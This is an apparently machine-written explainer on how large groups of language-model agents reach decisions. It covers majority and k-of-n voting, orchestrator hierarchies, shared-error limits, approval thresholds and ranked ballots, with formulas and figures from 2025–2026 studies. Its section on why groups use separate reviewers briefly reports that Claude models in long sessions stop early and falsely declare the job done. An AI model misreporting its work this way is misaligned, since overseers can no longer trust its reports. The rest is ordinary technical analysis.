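# Voting, hierarchy and markets as ways to organize large groups of language model agents

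## How a group of agents reaches one decision

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. By itself, it answers a prompt and stops. Engineers make it an agent by adding software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, running a program or editing a file, then read the result and choose the next step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often toward a set goal.

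*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes the loop step by step. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *x*ₜ and retrieves relevant information from its memory *m*ₜ. It reasons about both, plans toward its goal and picks an action *u*ₜ. A tool carries out the action and returns a result *o*ₜ. The agent adds the triple (*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ) to its memory, which gives *m*ₜ₊₁, and starts again. An early mistake can therefore stay in memory and affect what the agent does hundreds of steps later.

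Several agents working on one task form a collective when a procedure, called the decision rule, combines their outputs into a single decision or product. Most experiments comparing these rules date from 2025 and 2026.

### Why people run many agents at once

The most obvious reason to use more than one agent is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and everything an agent reads stays in that window. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding tool, describes long sessions that fill up with files, tangents and half-finished thoughts, which make the work slower and more expensive. A second agent sent to find out how an old service handles logins uses its own window and returns a summary to the first.

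Separate context windows also let agents work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of five independent subtasks. A single agent that does them in sequence still has the text from the first four in its context window when it reaches the fifth. Five agents with one subtask each hold only the text for their own subtask, and presumably finish sooner.

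A group can also have a separate agent check the work. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists problems that its Claude models show in long sessions. They stop early and declare the job done, for example after 35 of 50 items in a security review. They favor their own findings when they have to judge them. They also lose details of the original instructions as the software condenses old text to save room. A separate reviewer with a short, fixed job avoids some of these problems, if only because it has no findings of its own to favor.

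Using many agents to reach a decision costs money. Multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for agents in general, according to June 2025 figures from Anthropic quoted by the developer Simon Willison. The benefit of extra agents does not always justify their cost. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li and Gu (2026) found diminishing returns from adding agents that all ran the same model, which they attributed to the overhead of coordination. By October 2026 Anthropic was telling developers that fewer helper agents can mean better quality at lower cost.

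### Nine agents and one software change

Suppose nine agents must decide whether a company accepts a rewrite of its web shop's login code. Each agent reads the change, and six are for it and three against. One of the three objectors has found a real flaw (a customer who logs out on one device stays logged in on another). Whether the company accepts the change depends on the decision rule.

A group of agents can decide by voting. Suppose nine agents vote on a proposed change, with six in favor and three against, including one that found a hole in it. Under majority rule, the change passes. If there were a third option, such as sending the change back for repairs, the group could use plurality rule, under which the most common answer wins even with fewer than five votes. A stricter group can use a k-of-n rule, which passes a proposal only if at least k of the n agents approve it, so this change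 would fail if k were seven. The agents can also use a consensus protocol, in which they discuss the change until a set share of them, up to all nine, agree on one answer. The discussion lets the agent that found the hole show it to the others, but they may also talk it out of its objection.

In a hierarchy, one of the nine agents acts as orchestrator. It gives each of the other eight, the workers, a part of the review, such as running the tests, looking for security holes or finding other code that depends on the login functions. It then reads their reports and decides without a vote. The effect of the security hole on the decision depends on how much weight the orchestrator gives to one paragraph in eight reports.

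A group can also let each agent veto a change on matters within its own specialty. A security agent, for example, can block a change over a security flaw, and a database agent can block it over a database flaw. A single agent can then stop a flawed change, but only if the flaw falls within its specialty, and a flaw that falls between two specialties may be no agent's responsibility.

With bidding, each of the nine agents states a price or its chance of getting the review right, and the one with the best offer reviews the login code and decides whether to accept the change. The result then depends heavily on calibration, the match between an agent's stated chance of success and its actual success rate. If the most confident agent is one of the six that missed the hole, the change goes in.

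### Who talks, who works, who decides

People who describe groups of agents often don't distinguish between who may talk to whom, who does which part of the work, and who decides. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by their network of connections, division of goals, way of exchanging messages, roles and memory, but not by how the group settles on one answer. In *Run agents in parallel*, a page of the Claude Code manual, Anthropic has users ask who coordinates the work, whether the workers need to talk to each other and whether they edit the same files.

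Which agents can message each other and which agent is in charge can vary separately. In Claude Code, ordinary subagents report only to the conversation that started them, while members of an agent team message each other directly. Both arrangements have one Claude session in charge.

A hierarchy can also carry a vote. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tree of agents in which each branch forwards its number of votes in favor and leaves the majority decision to the root. Forwarding counts instead of verdicts can change the outcome. If the nine reviewers are split into three branches of three, and the change gets three votes in one branch and one in each of the others, the root counts five votes out of nine and accepts it. If each branch had sent only its own majority verdict, the root would have counted one acceptance and two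 rejections and rejected the change.

Agents can divide labor without assigned roles, as they did in ScaleMAS, a system Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. No agent in ScaleMAS has a role, messages another agent or hands out work. Each agent publishes finished pieces of work to a shared store and searches what others have put there. On a test of hard research questions, agents sometimes reached a correct answer using a key document that another agent had found and they had never opened. These cases made up 9% of correct answers with two agents and 24% with eight.

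An experiment that compares an orchestrator with a debate among equals changes at once how the agents communicate, what roles they have and how they decide, so readers cannot tell which change caused a difference in scores.

### Four questions to ask of a structure

Reid and colleagues stress that a group can fail even when each member passes its own tests. Anyone choosing a structure therefore has to consider how errors spread through the group, whether its members follow one another instead of judging independently, who is responsible for the result, and what a human overseer can check.

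Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a bar chart. Other agents buy materials and schedule the factory from its forecast. Language model agents typically accept what a peer gives them, so the mistake can grow at each step. A vote can cancel one agent's mistake, but not a mistake that most of the voters share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of majority voting among agents that run the same model. Error correlation is the degree to which agents are wrong on the same cases. If nine copies of one model all overlook the hole in the login code, they will approve the code unanimously. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this "confabulation consensus". The damage can be measured as error amplification, which is the group's error, by a stated metric,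 divided by a single agent's error on the same tasks. A ratio above 1 means the group does worse than one agent alone.

Agents herd when they adopt an answer because others hold it, whatever its merits. Herding that suppresses a better answer is called groupthink. From outside, herding can look the same as agents making the same error independently, but it can only happen when agents see each other's answers. Reid and colleagues consider the risk high in swarms, which are loose groups whose members talk a great deal and have no central controller. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones, or overturn what each model preferred alone. In the login example, the agent that found the hole might drop its objection after reading six approvals.

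Responsibility for the result is partly a legal matter, since an agent cannot pay damages and some person or company has to. Those people need to know what to repair, which requires failure attribution, the process of finding which agent and which step caused the failure. Suppose intruders get in through the login code a week later. If the change passed by the six-to-three vote, no single approval made the difference, because it would still have passed if any one of the six had switched sides. If an orchestrator made the decision, it is the obvious suspect, though the mistake may be in a worker's report. Qi and colleagues warn in their survey that in long runs, the chain from cause to failure becomes so hard to follow that finding the cause by hand is no longer practical.

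Most human overseers will not read nine full reviews, and what they see instead depends on how the agents are organized. A vote tally is easy to check but gives no reasons. An orchestrator can give reasons for its verdict, but they summarize reports that the overseer may never have opened. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, have each agent post a short summary to a group chat, without the detailed record of its actions. A person can follow the chat and add a message that every later agent will read, but anyone who reads only the chat depends on each agent's own account of what it did. ScaleMAS is stricter and rejects a message unless the agent states what each piece of earlier work it cites contributed, so a reader can trace a claim back and check it.

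### What builders have chosen

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, classified 52 multi-agent systems from 2023 and early 2024 by how they reach a decision. Of the 37 systems with a collective rule, 36 leave the decision to one agent or a small group, or use plurality voting. In 23 systems, which they call "dictatorial", the decision is made by one agent, such as a leader, judge, commander or critic, or in one case by a small inner circle. Another 13 use plurality voting, a category in which they include strict majority and unanimous consensus. One system picks the option with the highest score on an outside measure of benefit. Of the 15 systems with no collective rule, some pass work down a fixed line, some only simulate social life, and two leave the decision to humans.

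Zhao and colleagues thought this range of methods was too narrow. A lone decider is a single point of failure, and plurality voting ignores everything on a ballot except the top choice. However, the ranked ballots they tried mostly scored close to plurality. Their survey is now dated, since it covers systems that ran on models of the GPT-4 generation or older, and people have tried many more methods since.

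*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared decision rules using only Llama 3 models. Consensus did best on questions of knowledge, while votes and a single judge did better on logic. By mid-2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* listed several alternatives to the simple majority. A system can weight votes by confidence or past accuracy. A k-of-n rule lets up to n − k agents fail without blocking a decision. In the Delphi method, the agents vote, see the anonymous results, revise, and repeat until the answers converge.

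Other designs don't rely on a single count of final answers. The auditing paper inspects the agents' lines of reasoning, and *Selective Verification* works out when a close vote is worth checking before it is accepted. Claude Code can run a tournament, in which several agents attempt the same task and a judging agent compares the results two at a time. ScaleMAS has something like a running vote, because its search function favors work that other agents have cited. When Qi and colleagues switched off the citation ranking in a test with eight agents, accuracy on the research questions fell from 60.0% to 40.8%.

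### How large the groups are

Most of the evidence comes from small groups, typically 3 to 20 agents. Sander and colleagues tested groups of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Zhao and colleagues used ten voters and found that most of their voting rules began to help at three. The main ScaleMAS tests had 1 to 16 agents and an extension had 128; a few experiments by other groups reach 256 or 1,000. Engineers use more agents than most researchers do. Claude Code has a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents, and its scripted workflows allow 16 at a time and 1,000 per run, according to trilogyai, in *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows*. But running hundreds of agents does not mean that hundreds of them vote. In the rewrite of the programming tool Bun described in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, hundreds of agents wrote code but only two reviewed each file. Results from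 five agents also can't safely be applied to five hundred, since Flint et al. found that the effects of interaction change nonlinearly with group size. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites papers in which ten agents helped and others in which they did not, with no common measure to compare them. It proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many of the agents contribute independent evidence. For a vote, this is the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent voters who would carry the same information as the actual, correlated ones.

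## Majority voting and the limit set by shared errors

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than wrong and that voters err independently, meaning that one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another voter's mistake more likely. Under these conditions, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

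Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, write the accuracy of the majority as a sum. With N voters who are each right with probability p, it is

Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N, and each term is the chance that exactly k of them are right. For nine voters who are each right 80% of the time, the terms are 6.6% for five correct votes, 17.6% for six, 30.2% for seven, 30.2% for eight and 13.4% for nine. They add up to 98.0%. If the nine reviewers of the login code met both conditions at that level, they would make a wrong decision about once in fifty changes, where a single reviewer would make one in five.

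The theorem also implies that voting reduces accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and the company would do better to ask one of them.

This matters even for a good model, because no model is equally good at every question. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, follows a single question on which each vote is right with probability q. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy of the majority by

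C(2n + 1, n + 1) · [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ · (2q − 1).

The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below, so extra votes help on questions the agents usually get right and hurt on the rest. In one of Liu's example populations, 60% of questions have q = 0.8 and 40% have q = 0.3. A single vote is right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises to 62.4% with three votes and 63.0% with five, but it is 62.8% with nine and falls back toward 60% as more are added. Liu cites an older experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions also rose and then fell as the number of votes grew.

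The simplest way to get many voters is to ask one model the same question many times. A vote among these samples settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 13 small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and teams of up to 30 agents. On a set of grade-school math problems, the chance that at least one agent had the right answer rose from 34% for one agent to 54% for thirty, but the vote's accuracy barely rose. The scores are low partly because most of the models had to answer before explaining. Sometimes the samples hardly differ. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a study of models that vote on people's behalf, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people it represented. The error for the group it represented least accurately was statistically indistinguishable between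 five runs and one.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Using different models should help, since companies train them separately. How much it helps depends on the error correlation, and the survey statistician Leslie Kish supplied a formula in 1965 that converts correlation into a number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

Here k is the number of voters and φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The average of k independent votes has 1/k the variance of a single vote. Positively correlated errors make this reduction smaller, and n_eff is the number of independent votes that would give the same reduction. It equals k when φ̄ = 0 and falls to 1 when φ̄ = 1.

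Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five of them were worth 1.96 votes on average. At that correlation, an infinite panel would be worth 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

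The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two further sets of sentence pairs, the best member beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members kept their own error patterns at each level of difficulty but made their mistakes independently. The simulated panel scored about 94% on the main test, 22 points more than the real one.

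Unanimity was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time, so all nine made the same mistake on 29 pairs. Equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right on well over 99.9% of unanimous pairs. When at least one judge dissented, accuracy dropped to 63.1%, so human reviewers can still use split votes to choose which pairs to check.

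Kohli tested whether better ways of counting votes could recover some of the 22 points. The Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement alone, scored 70.7%, below the plain majority. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Over four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, borrowed from portfolio theory, chooses weights to offset correlated errors. It closed about 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. Weights can only shift influence among the votes that exist, so every weighted vote returns the same wrong answer on those 29 pairs.

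Some of this correlation may come from the nine models sharing defensible readings, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and an answer counts as wrong if it disagrees with most of the annotators. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains 6.8% of the gap. However, this estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, so it doesn't account for pairs that people find easy and models find hard.

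Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. The correlation was also high when the task was to choose the better of two responses, where the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes. The votes were even less independent in *Unanimously Bullish* (late 2026), in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made calls on stocks with an error correlation of 0.96, so their three votes were worth only 1.03. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

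The effective number of votes also gives a rough forecast of accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* treats a majority vote among correlated agents as a vote among n_eff independent ones, and approximates the vote count with a normal distribution. Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and with 2.18 effective votes the approximation predicts a panel accuracy of about 71%. The actual panel scored 72.0%. The match is partly luck, since the approximation assumes two possible answers and the task had three.

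### The error floor

Kish's formula limits how many votes a panel is worth, and a related result limits how accurate it can become. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe shared errors with a hidden score. On each question, agent j has the score

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

and gives a wrong answer when the score falls below a cut-off. U is the same for all agents and stands for whatever makes a question treacherous for every one of them, such as misleading wording or a gap in the data they all learned from. ξⱼ is the agent's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ, called the latent correlation, sets how much of the score the agents share.

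As the group grows, the individual luck cancels out and U remains. On some questions U is so low that each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, and there more agents only make the wrong majority more certain. The share of such questions is the error that an infinitely large majority cannot get below:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and p is the accuracy of one agent. For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842. If ρ = 0.6, dividing this by √0.6 = 0.775 gives 1.087, and Φ(−1.087) is 0.139. So a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents, each wrong 20% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time. At ρ = 0.3, it would be wrong 6% of the time.

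*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives this floor for majority voting. Turkmen and colleagues prove that when true and false statements are equally common, no other way of combining the votes gets below it, even one based on exact knowledge of how the agents' errors depend on each other. Moving the voting threshold away from one half can still help when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

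The value of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, math solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. When one model answered repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three answers was hardly better than one. Correlations varied widely between pairs of models, though. Over the range that Li and Hai measured across families, majority voting among agents with 80% accuracy would leave anywhere from 21% to 90% of a single agent's error in place.

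The latent correlation is easy to confuse with the φ̄ in Kish's formula because ρ often stands for both. φ̄ measures correlation between the errors themselves, coded as zeros and ones, while the latent correlation measures it between the hidden scores behind them and is usually larger. Two agents that are each right 80% of the time and have a latent correlation of 0.6 have a correlation of only about 0.37 between their errors. Kohli's 0.391 and Li and Hai's 0.6 therefore describe roughly the same degree of dependence. Mistakenly using 0.37 instead of 0.6 in the floor formula would give 8% rather than 14%.

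Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports that an early version of the analysis mistakenly used the correlation between errors in the hidden-score model instead of the latent correlation. On 330 math problems answered by 67 language models, the correlation between errors was 0.53 and the latent correlation was 0.78. With 0.53, the hidden-score model predicts that all 67 fail together on 0.16% of problems. With 0.78, it predicts 2.1%. They all failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so even the correct version underestimates how often large groups fail together. Chen attributes this to a few problems that every language model gets wrong, which no average over pairs can capture.

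Agents' individual error rates and the correlations between pairs of agents' errors don't determine how accurate their majority vote will be. For example, two teams of three agents might answer questions on history, law, physics and chemistry, with each subject equally common. In team A, all three agents fail on history, and a different agent fails on each of the other three subjects. In team B, no agent fails on history, and a different pair fails on each of the other subjects. In both teams, every agent is wrong half the time and the errors of any two agents are uncorrelated. Yet team A's majority is right on three quarters of the questions and team B's on one quarter.

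Some shared errors do not limit a majority's accuracy. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a majority still converges on the truth if the common causes never push the agents' accuracy on a question below one half. Correlation then only slows convergence. It is hard to know whether agents meet that condition without a set of questions with known answers. Discussion before the vote can also add correlation.

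### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) gave 15 newer models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong options 87% of the time on average.

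Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to shared errors, but the models' unequal ability is probably part of the cause. The 15 models scored from 0.577 to 0.905, and each had one vote, so ten mediocre models could overrule the four or five good ones. Chen measured this effect with all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. The majority vote of three scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on easier questions. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. On a set of math problems, where the models' errors overlapped more, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

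The Colombian vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost 10 points above their average, so voting is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which model is best. But a set of questions with known answers is enough to find out, and a vote often does no better than its best member. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models checked other models' solutions. The best judge reached roughly 89.5% alone, and juries of three drawn from the five best judges added 0.06 points.

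Chen gives a ceiling of 1 − β on the accuracy of voting, or any other method that picks one of the agents' answers, where β is the share of questions that every agent gets wrong. On the Colombian questions the ceiling is 98.4%, and the vote was far below it. The ceiling is lower on other tasks. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple-choice, but there were 10 that no model got right when the models had to write their own answers.

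Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested ways to correct wrong majority votes. They had each of three models answer 150 competition math questions 16 times and took a separate vote for each model. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was missing from the 16 more often than not. They then collected eight more answers, which could overturn the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Eight more answers reasoned out by the same model almost never changed the result. Answers from eight programs that the model wrote and a computer ran did better. When at least six had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions and overturned no correct ones. Eight answers from a stronger model also helped, but using the stronger model alone was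 at least as good.

Choosing models from different companies is a common way to look for independent errors, and it achieves less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ (here the ordinary correlation between zeros and ones), this happens with probability

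p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term depends only on how accurate the models are. In one version of the test, each model's verdict was read from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families then cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, shared false acceptances rose slightly. Turkmen and colleagues had more success by choosing each model for the new information it adds to the group, which they estimated from questions with known answers. On three datasets, this beat picking the most accurate models.

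### Scattered errors and small steps

Voting works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because under plurality rule the right answer then needs fewer votes to win. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if draws are independent, there are A possible answers, and the most likely answer leads the next by a margin γ in probability, a plurality of K votes returns that answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2). If an agent answers a math problem correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong numbers 10% of the time, the margin is 0.3, and a plurality of 200 votes would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If all the mistakes gave the same wrong number, each vote would have a 60% chance of going to that number, and it would win almost every time. The Colombian questions were closer to this second case.

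*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a striking success for voting. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution themselves failed with more than five or six disks.

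MAKER gives each agent one move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent replies with the next move and the position that results, which the system passes to the next agent. Several agents answer independently for each move, and the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong votes go to the same rival, the right move wins with probability

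pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, made mistakes on the order of one in a thousand moves. At exactly that rate, a run without voting would have practically no chance of getting through a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose three, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move. Voting on each move stopped once one option had the required lead, so most moves were settled after the first three votes, while one took 18 rounds.

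Voting worked here even though all the votes came from one model, the arrangement that did badly in Li and Hai's measurements, because the mistakes were of a different kind. A model that accepts a false claim will probably accept it again. GPT-4.1-mini could make each move correctly but occasionally slipped, on different moves each time. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong in both.

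Before counting votes, MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, since a model that writes so much about one move has usually become confused. This filtering barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which can make the vote pick the wrong move.

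The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. The researchers knew the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose k before the full run. It was also always clear whether two answers matched. A review of login code has none of these advantages, and nobody has shown that it divides into steps that a model gets right almost every time. Even in the puzzle, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and Meyerson and colleagues warn that one such step can make a whole run fail in a long task.

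## Approval thresholds, ranked ballots and consensus

A group that reviews proposals can accept a bad one or reject a good one, and these mistakes rarely do equal harm. If the nine reviewers of the login code reject a good rewrite, the company loses some work, but if they accept a flawed one, strangers may get into customers' accounts. Under a k-of-n rule, raising k, the number of approvals a proposal needs, makes the group less likely to accept bad proposals but more likely to reject good ones, and lowering k does the reverse.

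The standard analysis of this trade-off is Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), which models managers evaluating investment projects. Each manager approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and tells the others only yes or no. If the managers judge independently, the chance that a project gets at least k approvals is the sum used in Condorcet's theorem, starting at k approvals instead of at a majority. The approval probability in the sum is p₁ for good projects and p₂ for bad ones. The table applies this formula to an example from Li and Hai, in which five independent agents each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones.

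| Approvals needed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 1.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 of 5 | nearly 100% | 76% |

Unanimity blocks almost every bad proposal but loses two thirds of the good ones. Accepting a proposal on any single approval does the reverse.

Sah and Stiglitz call these two extremes hierarchy and polyarchy. Their hierarchy is a chain of reviewers, with no orchestrator, in which each reviewer sees only what the previous one approved. A chain accepts the same proposals as a unanimous vote but can need far fewer reviews, because it stops at the first rejection (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*). In the example above, a chain of five agents would need an average of 1.3 reviews for a bad proposal and 3.4 for a good one, while a vote always takes five.

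### How costs set the threshold

The best k depends on how much harm each mistake does. Li and Hai write the expected loss from a threshold as

(share of good proposals rejected) + κ · (share of bad proposals accepted).

The weight κ is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by the harm of accepting a bad one and divided by the harm of rejecting a good one. If one code change in ten is bad, and accepting a bad change does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, κ is (0.1 / 0.9) × 50, or about 5.6.

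Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the decision only on proposals with exactly k approvals, so it reduces the loss if enough of those proposals are bad. In the example, 20.5% of good proposals and 8.8% of bad ones get exactly three approvals, so requiring a fourth reduces the loss when κ is above 20.5 / 8.8, or 2.3. A simple majority is best when κ is between 0.19 and 2.3, and unanimity is best only when κ is above 28. With κ at 5.6, the company should require four approvals out of five.

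Sah and Stiglitz proved in 1988 that a majority is the best threshold when κ is 1 and each reviewer is equally likely to make either mistake. They also found that the best threshold k rises as the group grows, but by less than one for each added member.

Reviewers can also be arranged in several layers. Suppose two chains of two agents each review a proposal, and the group accepts it if either chain does. With the same approval rates, this accepts 87% of good proposals and 12% of bad ones, which does better than a single agent on both measures. Sah and Stiglitz showed that if reviews were free, enough such layers would make screening perfect.

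That result assumes that the agents make errors independently. At a latent correlation of 0.6, which is typical between different models, a unanimity rule among the five agents accepts about 5% of bad proposals instead of 0.1%, and 55% of good ones instead of 33%. As the correlation approaches 1, the results at every threshold approach those of a single agent.

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence for a proposal than a nearly unanimous one when agents' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, for example because the agents all believe the same popular myth. In Li and Hai's example with nine agents, eight approvals are better evidence than nine.

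These calculations also assume that a reviewer approves equally often under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argue that the structure of an organization affects the errors people make within it. An agent whose prompt mentions four other reviewers might approve more readily than one that decides alone.

### Thresholds for 28 models

Li and Hai tested whether choosing k from measured error rates works in practice. They used the 174,384 votes from 28 models described in the previous section, each a one-word verdict to approve or reject. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had to answer without reasoning first. Li and Hai used half of the items to estimate how often each model approves good and bad proposals and how strongly the models' errors are correlated. They then chose a threshold for each of many committees of three to nine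 voters and measured the loss on the other half. They repeated this for five values of κ, from one quarter to four.

Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (losses are multiplied by 100). Choosing the threshold k from the costs and each model's own error rates, as if errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlation between errors reduced it to 50.77, which is 15.7% below majority voting. About four fifths of the total reduction came from the first step. The two methods of choosing k gave different thresholds in 41% of cases, so many of those differences must have had little effect on the loss.

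A company can therefore get most of the benefit without modeling correlation, by estimating how much each mistake costs and testing each agent on some proposals with known answers. However, the test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used for estimation, and a company's own proposals may differ more from its test cases. The average also gives equal weight to all five values of κ, and a company whose κ is close to 1 would probably gain less. Committees of repeated answers from one model gained only 2%, compared with about 20% for committees that included different models.

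### What ranked ballots add

Thresholds work for a choice between yes and no. With three or more options, the lower choices on a ballot can change the result. Suppose the nine reviewers can accept the login change, send it back for repairs or reject it, and they rank the options as follows:

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | accept | repair | reject |
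| 3 | reject | repair | accept |
| 2 | repair | reject | accept |

The same ballots give a different winner under each of three reasonable rules. Under plurality rule, the change passes with four votes, although five of the nine agents rank accept last. Instant-runoff voting eliminates repair, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its two votes to reject, which then wins five to four. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so repair wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. Repair also beats each rival in a direct comparison, five to four against accept and six to three against reject.

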